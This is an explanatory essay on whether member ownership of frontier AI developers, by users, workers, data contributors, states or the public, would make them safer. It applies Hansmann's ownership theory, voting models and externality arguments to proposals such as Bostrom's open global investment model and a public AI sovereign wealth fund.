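# Cooperative and Mutual Ownership of Frontier AI Developers

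## What member ownership is, and who proposes it for AI developers

A cooperative is a business that belongs to the people or firms that use it, supply it or work in it, usually with one vote per member. A mutual is a company, typically a bank or an insurer, that belongs to its customers and has no outside shareholders. Both forms are old and common. American farmers sell a large part of their corn, wheat, oranges and nuts through cooperatives, and in many towns in the American West the customers own the electricity company.

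No frontier developer, meaning an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, is a conventional cooperative or mutual. OpenAI and Anthropic have shareholders, though a nonprofit holds some power over OpenAI's board and a trust holds some over Anthropic's. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have nevertheless proposed that users, workers, data contributors, citizens or states should own such developers or new rivals to them. Most of them argue from fairness or from the danger of concentrated power. They offer much less on whether a member-owned developer would also be safer.

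### Two rights

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings, meaning what is left after it has paid everyone it owes. Control means formal control, such as the right to elect the board and vote on a merger, so shareholders who never vote are still owners.

Owners nearly always deal with the firm in some other way too, by buying from it, working for it, selling to it or supplying its capital. Hansmann calls an ordinary company a "capital cooperative" because it distributes votes and profits in proportion to money invested, much as some farm cooperatives distribute both in proportion to crops delivered. Changing from shareholder to member ownership moves the rights to votes and profits from investors to another of these groups. A nonprofit has no owners, because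 the people who control it may not take its earnings.

| Form | Who controls it | Who receives the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer cooperative | Customers, usually one vote each | Customers, usually by how much they buy |
| Worker cooperative | Workers, usually one vote each | Workers, often by hours or pay |
| Mutual | Depositors or policyholders | The same customers, through better rates or dividends |
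| Nonprofit | A board, which often picks its own successors | Nobody; the money must go to the stated purpose |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, by number and class of shares | Shareholders |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, by number and class of shares | Shareholders |

The last two rows match because a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company only in that its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' interests. A business corporation can become a cooperative in all but name by issuing its voting shares only to workers or customers, so an AI developer could become member-owned without reincorporating under a different statute.

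A member is a person or body that has both a vote and a claim on the surplus because of its dealings with the enterprise, not because of invested capital. A citizens' panel that advises a laboratory has no members in this sense. Employees who hold stock come close, but their ownership is no longer tied to their work once they can sell their shares to anyone.

### Four tests, and the people outside

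Four properties matter most when the product is dangerous. Decision speed is the time from recognizing a problem to making a binding decision on it. For example, if testers discover a week before launch that a new model can break into hospital networks, decision speed is how long it takes until someone with the authority to stop the launch does so. Risk appetite is how much chance of serious loss an organization accepts in return for gain. An AI developer shows its risk appetite when it chooses between starting the next, stronger model now and waiting until the safeguards are ready.

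Capture means that some group other than the one named in the rules has control in practice. A developer's charter may put the public first while the investors who must fund the next training run decide what happens. Accountability is the ability of those entitled to judge the leaders to learn what they did, and to correct or remove them. Members who never hear that managers overruled the safety team cannot punish anyone for it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists disclosure duties and whistleblower provisions among the drawbacks that AI companies then saw in a stock market listing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.)

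These properties conflict, because an executive who can halt a launch within an hour can also approve one that quickly, before any member knows about it.

External harm, a separate matter, is loss that falls on people who neither own the enterprise nor have a contract with it. If a criminal uses a model to help spread a disease, most of the victims will never have had an account with the company. A cooperative of users could score well on all four tests and still vote for fewer refusals and earlier releases, because its members would enjoy the better product while strangers bore most of the risk. The cooperative form does not oblige members to consider those strangers. The theory of the commons sets a wider standard. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived fisheries and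 irrigation systems. One of these principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. For a frontier model, that may be everyone, and several of the proposals below move toward making everyone a member.

### Users, workers and communities

The mildest scheme is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a note that Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein addressed to the AI companies themselves. *Shared Code* would keep the companies but give workers, users and the wider public a say in how they are run. Workers would gain committees with a say in decisions that management now makes, or seats on the board, as in Germany. They might also gain votes through stock. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees a class of shares with ten times the votes of common stock, and Schneider, Siddarth and Stein expect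 this to give employees majority control of the board in time. Users and the wider public would be represented by a stakeholder council, a rotating group of experts and ordinary people that might hold its own board seat. Separate juries of specialists would score the severity of a model's social effects when it was unclear whether those effects were acceptable.

To protect the company's purpose, a perpetual purpose trust could also own the company, or an outside body could hold a "golden share" with the power to block specified breaches of the mission. The golden share bears most directly on safety because its holder would gain nothing from a launch that it could block, but it is also the part furthest from member ownership.

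The note gives less detail about money. A trust could include profit-sharing for employees in its purpose, but the Collective Intelligence Project concedes that trust-owned companies usually need positive cash flow before they can take on debt or equity, and that frontier laboratories generally did not have it. The council's decisions "may or may not be binding", and each company decides how many seats workers get, so a developer could adopt all of the proposal's language without giving up any power. The Project also acknowledges that employees cannot be counted on to act in the public interest, particularly when a few of them stand to become very rich.

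*Shared Code* also mentions other firms as possible members. Visa began as Bank of America's own card system, which the bank licensed to other banks. According to Hansmann, those banks held back because they feared being exploited once they had committed, and Bank of America eventually sold the system to them. Companies that build products on someone else's model are in a similar position. Visa later converted to investor ownership, a change known as demutualization, and *Shared Code* does not explain what would keep an AI version from doing the same.

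Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?* (2025), start from existing cooperatives and leave out the big laboratories. Small AI cooperatives would federate to share computing and costs. Cities and regions would fund them, or require public services to use them, and might take stakes that carry no control. Communities would build their own data centers. Some AI cooperatives already operate, such as Transkribus, whose software reads handwriting, but none is near the frontier. Scholz and Tortorici think the cost of computing, research and talent makes it nearly impossible for small cooperatives to compete there. They also expect growth to cause problems. At Mondragon, the Basque network of worker cooperatives, most of the workforce is now outside the cooperative structure.

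In *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, Tortorici and Scholz (2026) want cooperatives to counter that drift by openly committing to socialism and allying with unions and social movements, even if doing so splits the cooperative movement. A shared creed might make capture by managers harder, but it would not determine how the federation would count votes or divide a surplus, or who in it could stop a training run.

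### Collective ownership of converted laboratories

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose taking over existing laboratories, the core ones of which could become not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and "collective ownership". They write from post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should give up growth in output as a goal. The alignment problem in AI research is how to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. They argue that companies racing for profit, in an economy built around endless growth, will produce systems that pursue the same goals, so the economy has to change as well as the training methods.

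They cite research suggesting that democratic and not-for-profit businesses meet people's real needs better than shareholder-owned ones and respond better to environmental problems. No democratically owned firm has run a frontier laboratory, so this evidence applies to AI developers only by analogy. It is also doubtful that converting a single laboratory would bring these benefits, because it would still face rivals driven by profit.

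The proposal also leaves central questions about ownership open. A nonprofit has no owners under Hansmann's definition, so combining "not-for-profit" with "collective ownership" leaves it unclear who would vote and whether anyone would receive the surplus. O'Neill and colleagues do not say how the converted laboratories would raise capital, who would sit on their boards or what present shareholders would get. They also cast doubt on the worker-owned version of their idea, because AI affects everyone in the world and not only the people who work for its developers. They think this makes a strong case for nationalizing AI development or moving it into an international institution modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Including everyone would take account of harm to people outside the companies, but they do not say who would vote on everyone's behalf.

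### Data contributors and the public

A claim to ownership of an AI company can also rest on having supplied its training data. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) opens with an internal Anthropic memo from the summer of 2021, which became public as an exhibit in the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic. The memo's unnamed author suggested treating a trained model as a kind of corporation, in which the people whose work trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the idea seriously in his margin notes. RadicalxChange says no AI company has since set up such an arrangement, because none can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

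Antitrust law now discourages writers, photographers and musicians from bargaining together. RadicalxChange proposes that Congress create an exception for them, like the one it gave farm cooperatives in 1922. Joint bodies would negotiate with the developers and go to binding arbitration if talks failed. They would divide the proceeds using two quantities that training already produces. They would estimate each source's share from the proportions in which a developer mixes its data sources, and the total to be shared from scaling laws, the measured relation between the amount of data and a model's performance. These arrangements concern money, and RadicalxChange does not say whether the contributors' equity would also carry votes or board seats. Without votes, the contributors would not be members.

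The group suggests "partial common ownership" for the public at large. A laboratory would name a price for any model above a certain capability, pay a recurring fee based on that price, and have to surrender the model to anyone who paid the price. With a hypothetical fee of 5 percent a year, a laboratory that valued its model at $100 billion would owe $5 billion annually. Declaring $40 billion instead would save it $3 billion a year, but it would risk losing the model for less than half its worth. Taiwan ran a system of this kind for land from 1954 to 1977, though only the state could buy at the declared price. In the fuller version of the proposal, a public trust would keep the model permanently and license safety-approved operators to run it on the same terms.

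RadicalxChange itself raises the best objection, which is that the highest bidder for a license is the operator who can extract the most revenue from the model. The public may want to restrain exactly that, so a democratic process would have to set the permitted uses first. Another objection is that a departing operator could keep a copy of the model, which is impossible with land. The essay also leaves open who would appoint the trustees, who would approve operators and how fast the trust could suspend a license in an emergency.

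### States

If the members are states, there are few enough of them to meet in a real assembly. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) address what they call bridge powers, countries with serious AI talent and computing capacity but too little to keep up alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A country outside the first two can buy foreign systems and become dependent on them, or hold back and fall behind. The case for a third option, pooling resources, rests on talent as well as computing capacity. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

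Members would contribute money, computing, data or staff, and their rights to use the resulting models could rise with their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues want oversight by member states combined with "operational autonomy for appointed leadership", to avoid the slow consensus that has hampered some earlier international projects. They describe the result they want but propose no voting rule or board to achieve it. They also leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, release them openly or keep them under central control, which is the decision that matters most for safety.

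Intelsat, the satellite consortium cited as a precedent, shows how much detail is still missing from the proposal. According to Bostrom's summary, Intelsat's member countries voted in proportion to their investment and use, a second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed supermajorities.

The blueprint makes responsible development a strategic goal, but most of the benefits it lists go to members rather than outsiders: privileged access for their industries, stronger militaries, and more weight in negotiations. A note adds that members with differing interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from others. That would spread the gains more widely, but it might also make it harder to hold back a model that some members thought too dangerous to release.

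### Bostrom's rival: let anyone invest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave the two rights with investors but let more people invest. In the fullest version of his open global investment model, a listed American company develops AGI, and individuals, pension funds and governments worldwide buy its shares, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Shares might carry different numbers of votes. Anyone could buy those with one vote, while those with 10 could go to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and those with 1,000 to founders. The host government would still regulate the company and could order it to stop, but would make as binding a commitment as possible not to seize it.

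Bostrom gives three reasons for this model. First, property rights are an old and well-tested institution, and he trusts them more than a structure invented for the purpose. Second, wide ownership gives powerful people in many countries a personal stake in leaving the company alone, and gives rival states a better option than racing or sabotage. Third, the model is close to present arrangements, so it could exist soon, whereas a United Nations project would be fairer in theory but slow to set up and unattractive to those who now hold the money and power.

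Bostrom also defends his model on grounds of equality, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person holds everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. For a project nationalized by the United States, it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share, because 4.2 percent of humanity would own all of it. This somewhat supports his model over nationalization, but the comparison measures only shares, and his share classes can distribute votes very differently. If founders held 1 percent of the stock in the 1,000-vote class and everyone else held one-vote stock, the founders would cast about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom calls his numbers illustrative and would like both shares and voting rights to be widely spread, but the model does not require this.

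Bostrom has thought harder about decision speed than the cooperative writers have. If AI advances very quickly, he expects regulation to lag and the outcome to depend on the judgment of whoever holds the key positions. He would compensate by tying company and government closely together, for example with officials inside the firm or a standing oversight board. He also argues that shareholders would want the company to take account of external harm, because AGI could change the world so much that they would feel the effects in their own lives, beyond any dividend. This is the best reason for thinking that broad ownership of any kind promotes caution, and it would apply equally to a cooperative with a hundred million users. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on particular groups, especially people too poor to own shares. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares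 for them.

### A share of the income is not a share of control

Much of the political interest in 2026 has gone to the idea of a public fund that holds AI stock. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that the idea attracts both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders. Such a fund can give people either of the two rights without the other. Alaska's fund, for example, pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth but gives them no vote in any oil company.

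OpenAI's version would mostly provide income. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to an American sovereign fund. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and describes the aim as sharing AI's returns with citizens. A holder of 5 percent can collect dividends but cannot outvote major shareholders, even with full voting rights.

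Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both voting rights in the largest AI companies and income from them. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would take half of these companies' stock through a one-time tax. The threshold is $200 million in annual AI sales, according to The Next Web (2026). The companies would have to pay in newly issued shares, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, so existing holders would keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of each company. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises a 5 percent annual dividend. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could block decisions they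 thought harmful. The president would nominate them from bipartisan lists supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board.

This is far more control than any of the cooperative proposals specifies, but ordinary Americans would not exercise it. They would receive the dividend but have no direct way to remove a commissioner. An evenly split board can also deadlock, and if stopping a launch takes a majority, the launch would then go ahead.

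Income from ownership may make owners less willing to exercise control. In the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay, participants worried that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. A government that paid every voter $1,000 a year from AI stock would have an incentive to keep a profitable but risky model on sale. People in other countries would bear part of that risk without receiving a dividend or having a vote.

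## What economic theory predicts about a member-owned AI developer

Farmers often own the company that sells their crops, but the people who run fast-food restaurants rarely own the chain they belong to. Hansmann explains both patterns by cost. A group that deals with a firm by contract bears contracting costs, because the firm can overcharge, trap or deceive it. If the group owns the firm instead, it bears ownership costs, which come from the risks it carries, the managers it fails to control and the decisions it gets wrong. Ownership tends to go to the group whose ownership makes the total of these costs lowest.

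The total covers everyone who deals with the firm. If group *j* owns a firm that deals with *n* groups, the total is

*O*(j) + *C*(1, j) + *C*(2, j) + … + *C*(n, j)

where *O*(j) is the cost of ownership by group *j*, and *C*(i, j) is what group *i* loses by contract when *j* is the owner. Take some invented figures for an AI developer, in billions of dollars a year. If investors own it, running it costs them 2, users lose 5 through high prices and hidden defects, and workers lose 2, for a total of 9. If users own it, they avoid the 5 but lose 6 by governing badly. Investors, who are now only lenders, lose 7, and workers still lose 2, for a total of 15. Investors should own this developer, although users have plenty to complain about. People who have no contract with the developer do not appear in the sum at all.

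### What each group loses by contract

Market power is the simplest reason for customers to own a firm. The electricity cooperatives of the American West spare their members both monopoly prices and the expense of regulating a monopolist. Brokers long owned the stock exchanges for a similar reason, and many exchanges became investor-owned once new technology gave brokers other places to trade. Users of AI can choose among several developers, so this argument for user ownership is only moderately strong now. It would be much stronger if one developer pulled far ahead. That developer would have money to spare for safety testing, but user-owners could vote to take the money as lower prices instead.

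Lock-in arises when a customer has invested so much in one supplier that leaving is expensive. This danger led banks to buy Visa. Several thousand local shopkeepers owned each of the seven national franchise systems, including Ace and True Value, that once sold most consumer hardware in the United States. Workers face a milder form of lock-in if their skills are useful mainly to their present employer.

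Fast-food chains also lock in their franchisees, yet investors usually own the chains. Hansmann thinks the likely reason is that one dirty restaurant hurts the whole chain, so the chain must be ready to expel bad operators, and co-owners find it hard to punish one another. An AI developer would likewise have to act quickly to cut off a member company that removed a model's safeguards or resold access to criminals. A cooperative might spend generously on detecting misuse and then hesitate to act against a member.

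Customers have another reason to become owners when they know less than the seller about what they are buying. Early in the 20th century, farmers could not judge what was in the fertilizer and hybrid seed they bought. Investor-owned producers exploited this, so farmers set up their own supply cooperatives. Investor-owned firms regained the market after federal disclosure rules helped make quality easy to check. Investor-owned insurers faced a worse temptation with whole life insurance, which pays out on the customer's death. They could gamble with decades of premiums, keep the winnings and leave the policyholders with the losses. Until American states began regulating insurers' reserves in the mid-19th century, only mutuals could sell such policies.

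AI users cannot easily tell how well a developer has tested its model or protected their data. User-owners would therefore have good reason to pay for safeguards that protect them. Comparisons of mutual and shareholder-owned banks can test whether customer ownership has this effect. The fertilizer case suggests that reliable outside testing could replace user ownership, because customers who can judge quality do not need to own the producer.

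The same problem explains why investors own most large companies. A firm that borrows nearly all its money for the long term can gamble with it, just as the early insurers could. Regulators can limit an insurer's investments because those are mostly financial assets with fairly visible risks. They cannot do this for most other businesses, so the suppliers of capital usually insist on owning the firm. A lender to an AI developer would find it very hard to judge whether the next training run was prudent. A developer owned by its users or workers would have to borrow from such lenders or raise the capital from its own members.

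Lawyers can own their firms partly because a law firm needs little capital. Investment banks needed more over time, and many moved from partner to investor ownership. Training frontier models takes far more money than most staff could supply, so economic theory predicts that a worker-owned laboratory would either stay small or bring in outside investors. Those investors might then demand an early launch as a condition of paying for the next model.

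### What each group loses as an owner

Investors with tradable shares can spread their money over many companies, but workers who own their employer could lose their wages and savings together. They should therefore spend more than investors would to prevent an accident that could close the company. However, they would be equally afraid of losing to a competitor, which would push them to move faster. Hansmann also doubts that risk often determines who owns a firm, since families still grow most American grain even though they bear far more risk than a large corporation would.

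Members should find it easier to control managers because they see the firm's work up close. In *The Cooperative Firm as Monitored Credit*, Hueth and Marcoul (2007) model a firm whose workers or suppliers also sit as its directors. These members monitor the managers without extra pay because a better-run firm can pay them more for their work or crops. Directors in one sample of American farm cooperatives received retainers of only $100 to $200. But members often lack training as directors, which enters the model as an added cost of monitoring.

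For an AI developer, this argument favors ownership by workers over ownership by users. A safety engineer may know that managers have shortened a test, while an ordinary subscriber learns only what the company publishes. But a worker who speaks up may lose his career and gains little as an owner. In a firm with 5,000 equal owners, preventing a $50 million loss saves each of them $10,000.

Hueth and Marcoul expect member ownership mainly in low-return businesses that outside investors will not finance. A cooperative can survive there because its members are willing to monitor the managers without pay. When returns are high, investors can afford to pay specialists to do the monitoring, and members are tempted to sell. In this account, the cooperative is a poor fit for frontier AI, with its large capital needs and hopes of enormous profits.

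Making decisions together may be the biggest drawback of shared ownership. Owners must learn about each issue, argue and form coalitions, and they may still choose badly. Most firms with many owners avoid the problem by choosing owners who want nearly the same thing. A typical farm marketing cooperative handles one crop, even though several crops would spread its risks. Some leading law firms once divided profits strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for hard work but avoided quarrels about who deserved more.

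AI users are a much more mixed group. A programmer may want fewer refusals, a hospital wants reliability, and a school may want strict filters. Workers differ too, since a delay gives safety researchers time to work but may cost the sales staff their bonuses. Investors differ less if they all hold the same kind of share and mainly want its price to rise. Their agreement makes decisions easier but not safer. Members with different interests could easily agree on safeguards that benefit everybody, such as protecting accounts from theft, but would struggle to agree on a costly delay.

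Hansmann observes that competition tends to weed out costly forms of ownership, and infers that the common forms are probably the low-cost ones. He admits that the evidence on mixed ownership is mostly casual observation. Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, rejects this kind of inference for worker cooperatives. Existing research on survival does not show that they perform worse than other firms, so they must be rare because people seldom start them. Workers lack wealth and credit, founders prefer to keep the gains for themselves, and organizing a group is hard. Olsen concedes that this explanation is incomplete, because workers could avoid these barriers by converting existing firms. The absence of a frontier AI cooperative is therefore weak evidence that one would be badly run, and may be better evidence that nobody could finance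 one.

### A vote on when to release

Once a member-owned AI developer has funding, its members must decide how long to test a new model. *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) compares two constitutions for a firm. In a nonprofit cooperative, consumers own the firm together and have one vote each. Under outside ownership, one outsider has all the control and takes all the profit. The founders must choose a constitution before anyone knows which issues will come up. When an issue arises, people have private information about it, so they cannot renegotiate to correct a bad decision.

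Under perfect competition, an outside owner makes the decision that gives customers and owner the greatest total benefit. Customers who dislike an offer can go elsewhere, so the owner has to serve them well. A cooperative typically does worse. If it has a cost advantage over the market, its members can use it to protect themselves from competition. Its decisions also follow the median voter, whose wishes may differ from the average member's.

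The other result favors the cooperative. When all members rank the options in the same order, they unanimously choose the best one, because the option every member likes most also gives the largest total benefit. An outside owner with market power typically does not choose it. He focuses on customers who might leave, because loyal customers will keep paying whatever he decides. Suppose hospitals that depend on an AI model want three more months of testing, while casual subscribers would switch to a rival that launched sooner. The owner has reason to launch sooner to keep the subscribers. If the more cautious customers were the ones likely to leave, he would test for longer than the average customer wanted.

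For example, the vote can go wrong when five members want to delay a release by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 months. The median is 2 months and the mean is 4. In a vote between the two, the first three members prefer 2, the fourth is equally far from both, and the last prefers 4, so the cooperative delays the release by 2 months.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how a member's loss grows with distance from their ideal delay. If it grows in proportion to the distance, the five members lose 16 units in total with a 2-month delay and 20 with a 4-month delay, so the median is better. If it grows with the square of the distance, the totals are 150 and 130, so the mean is better. The second assumption suits safety testing if the first months find the worst flaws, because being 10 months short of adequate testing is then much more than 10 times as bad as being one month short.

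The vote also doesn't reflect how strongly the most worried member feels. If that member wanted 60 months instead of 14, the mean would rise to 13.2 months, but the median would still be 2. With ideal delays of 0, 11, 12, 13 and 14 months, the vote would instead produce too long a delay, because the median is 12 and the mean is 10. Majority rule therefore produces too short a safety delay when a few members are exceptionally worried, and too long a one when a few are exceptionally impatient. The first case seems more likely for AI, because most users would notice a delay but only a few might expect to suffer badly from a failure.

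Members could reduce the problem by making a launch harder to approve. Suppose each of the original five members votes for release once their preferred delay has passed. They would release the model after 2 months under a simple majority rule, 3 months under a four-fifths rule, and 14 months under a unanimity rule. Requiring the same large majority to stop a launch would make the problem worse.

Hart and Moore's *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), a study of stock exchanges, found that a cooperative becomes relatively less efficient as competition increases and its members' interests become more skewed. Both conditions would probably hold for a frontier developer with a broad membership.

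### Pay, and members who will leave

Kremer (1997), in *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?*, applies the median voter model to wages. Members contribute money to buy equipment before they learn how able they are. Everyone can see each member's output, but not how much of it is due to ability and how much to effort. The members then vote on how pay should depend on output. If the median member is less able than the average, the majority votes to redistribute, and everybody has less reason to work hard.

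Suppose five researchers produce work worth $0.2 million, $0.3 million, $0.4 million, $0.6 million and $3.5 million. An equal split would pay each $1 million, so four would vote for it. The middle researcher, who produces $0.4 million, would still gain if the top researcher worked less hard, provided the total stayed above $2 million. The top researcher would quit a company with outside shareholders, but he would hesitate to leave Kremer's cooperative because he would forfeit the dividends on his contribution.

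Member ownership could make a developer more or less safe. Flatter pay weakens the financial incentive to push a launch through, but it also weakens the incentive to do difficult safety research. Talented people may join a less careful competitor instead. A researcher who objects to a launch also has to weigh the loss of dividends before resigning, which could lead the researcher to fight harder inside the laboratory or to keep quiet.

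A separate difficulty, the horizon problem, arises because members of many cooperatives share in the surplus only while they belong and cannot sell their membership at a price that reflects its future earnings. Suppose a safety program costs each member $100 now and saves each $40 a year for five years. Each member's savings total $200, ignoring interest, but a member who expects to leave after two years gets back only $80 and votes against the program. A shareholder can sell after two years to a buyer who will pay for the remaining $120 of benefits, if the buyer can see that they are real.

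Slow projects, such as research into how models reach their answers, are most at risk. Expensive new data centers would be at risk too, so the horizon problem might slow the whole laboratory rather than just its safety work. The problem comes from the rule about departing members, not from voting itself, and a cooperative could address it by letting them sell their places or by paying them for the investments they helped finance. Hueth and Marcoul describe work by Rey and Tirole in which cooperatives that charge newcomers an entry fee compete better with ordinary companies than those that admit them free. But high fees would shut out poorer members, and places that anyone could buy would gradually turn into ordinary shares.

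### A vote on technology

Workers may also vote for the technology that keeps them in the majority. *Institutional Inertia* (Valderrama, 2009) illustrates this with 15 explorers who must choose between an island of diamonds and an island of gold. They vote first on the island and then on how to share what they find, and cannot settle the shares in advance.

On the diamond island, 7 explorers can each produce 12, for a total of 84. The other 8 produce nothing, but they control the second vote. A productive explorer could earn 7 without the group's equipment, so the majority leaves each of them 7 and takes the other 5. This gives the majority 35, or about 4.4 each. On the gold island, the same 8 explorers can each produce 10, for a total of 80, and their majority lets them keep all of it. They therefore vote for gold, although the diamonds are worth more in total.

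A king who owned the equipment would choose diamonds, because he could take 35 on the diamond island and only 24 on the gold island. The explorers still refuse to sell to him, even for 35. Split among 15 people, that price gives each about 2.3, so a gold producer who could earn at most 7 under the king would end up with about 9.3 instead of 10. The explorers therefore keep cooperative ownership and the worse technology it led them to choose.

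The king's choice is not always the best one. If each gold producer made 11 instead of 10, gold would be worth 88, but he would still choose diamonds. In general, cooperatives in Valderrama's model are more inclined than outside owners to choose technologies that make many people moderately productive over those that make a few people very productive.

Most staff at an AI laboratory might know how to scale up the current kind of model, while only a minority could build a safer design. A worker majority might then reject the safer design and direct safety spending to methods that preserve existing jobs. The same wish to protect jobs could make worker-owners more cautious than outside owners about using AI to automate the laboratory's research, since automation might leave only a few workers productive.

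Valderrama suggests using the cooperative's constitution to limit redistribution, taking the most divisive issues out of majority voting, or giving more productive members more votes. Mondragon, for instance, limits direct votes on controversial matters such as the maximum pay gap. An AI cooperative could likewise set a minimum safety budget before anyone knew whose work it would favor.

### When strangers bear the harm

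In the models so far, losses fall only on people inside the firm. *Conflict and consensus in a theory of firm ownership with public goods* (Abrardi, Colombo and Mori, 2018) adds harm from using the product. Suppose each person who uses AI to mass-produce job applications makes it harder for every other applicant to get noticed, but nobody gains by stopping alone. In the model, a cooperative of identical users reaches the best result for its members by voting for a higher price, which makes them all cut back.

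A cooperative gives no weight to harm outside its membership. Abrardi and colleagues compare it to a town that discharges untreated wastewater into a river and harms only the people downstream. If AI use harms members and outsiders alike, the cooperative still does better than competing investor-owned firms, because it restrains the harm among its members. It may do worse than an investor-owned monopoly, which raises prices and sells less, and so protects outsiders as well. If members benefit from one another's use while outsiders suffer, the cooperative sells more than either competing investor-owned firms or an investor-owned monopoly would. The model assumes that investors feel none of the harm, so the monopolist's protection of outsiders is only a side effect of its high prices, and a developer that cut prices to win users would no longer provide it.

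Suppose that delaying a model would cost the members $100 million but lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would cut expected harm by $1 billion, a net gain to society of $900 million. If the members bear 5 percent of the harm, delaying saves them only $50 million in expected harm, so they release the model. They would delay if they bore 20 percent, because their savings would rise to $200 million.

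The break-even share is 10 percent, the $100 million cost divided by the $1 billion reduction in harm. It falls to 1 percent if the delay prevents $10 billion of expected harm and rises to 50 percent if it prevents only $200 million. Members who act in their own interest therefore guard best against very large dangers that are cheap to reduce.

Even a cooperative of 100 million users would include only about 1.25 percent of the world's people. If the harm fell evenly on everyone, waiting would save each member 12.5 cents and cost each member $1. Admitting more users would not change the vote, because each new user would face the same choice. The 5,000 owners of a worker cooperative would together save about $625 by waiting. Accident rates in worker cooperatives are much better evidence of how owners treat dangers to themselves than of how they would treat dangers to strangers.

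Uneven harm among members can make them even less likely to approve a delay. Suppose they bear 12 percent of the total harm, enough to justify a delay, but all of that share falls on two-fifths of them. If all members split the cost of waiting, the other three-fifths gain nothing from the delay and can outvote the rest.

Courts could make up some of the missing share by ordering the developer to compensate its victims. But limited liability protects owners' personal property from the firm's debts, which restricts how much victims can collect. A developer with $4 billion in assets could pay for only 4 percent of the disaster. Members who already bore 5 percent would then save at most $90 million by waiting, so they would still release the model. This limit usually applies to both cooperatives and ordinary companies.

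### Would diversified shareholders be more careful?

Bostrom replies that shareholders would feel the effects of AI in their own lives. Investors who own shares in many companies would also lose money if an AI accident damaged those companies. Suppose that $300 million of the $1 billion in expected harm would be losses in the value of other listed companies. A fund that owned 1 percent of the developer and 1 percent of all the others would lose $1 million from a delay but avoid $3 million in expected losses. The fund should therefore vote to delay, while the cooperative of 100 million users would vote to release.

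This is a serious argument for broad shareholding, but it depends heavily on who has the votes. An early investor might own 5 percent of the developer and 0.01 percent of everything else. Waiting would cost that investor $5 million and save them $30,000. Founders and staff are often in a similar position, and founders may hold extra votes. The fund also has to persuade managers, whose pay may depend on this company's share price. Hansmann points out that small, scattered shareholders monitor managers poorly.

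Stock prices also leave out much of what matters. Diversified shareholders are more likely than users to worry about a collapse of the financial system, but deaths in a poor country may barely affect the value of listed companies.

### Giving outsiders a vote

Some economists who study social enterprises have proposed widening Hansmann's sum to include the losses of people shut out of control, whether or not they have a contract with the firm. On this view, a firm should admit another group if doing so reduces those losses by more than it raises the cost of deciding together. In the example, admitting outsiders would be worthwhile if it led to the delay and cost less than $900 million in slower or worse decisions.

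This version assumes that members of each group agree with one another without difficulty and that any two groups find it equally hard to work together, which removes most of the difficulty that Hansmann's theory emphasizes. Sacchetti and Birchall (2018), in *The Comparative Advantages of Single and Multi-Stakeholder Cooperatives*, acknowledge that mainstream economic theory supports the view that ownership shared among several groups will not work. Italian social cooperatives do combine workers, users and volunteers, but they mostly provide welfare services, whose results members can usually see for themselves. Abrardi and colleagues find that bringing the affected outsiders into a consumer cooperative does not guarantee the best outcome, and that an investor-owned firm may still do better.

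The outcome depends on how many votes the outsiders get. In the example, a small minority of outsiders would change nothing, because the users would outvote them. If everyone in the world had one vote, the people who did not use the model would decide. They would favor the delay, but they would also favor a delay that cost users $100 million and prevented only $10 million of harm, because they would pay none of the cost. People not yet born would still have no vote.

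Separate assemblies for users, workers and outsiders would keep the largest group from deciding everything. If all three had to approve a launch, disagreement would delay it. The same rule could delay an urgent repair to a model already in use, unless members had agreed beforehand to let managers make repairs on their own.

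## Risk-taking by banks, credit unions and thrifts compared across ownership forms

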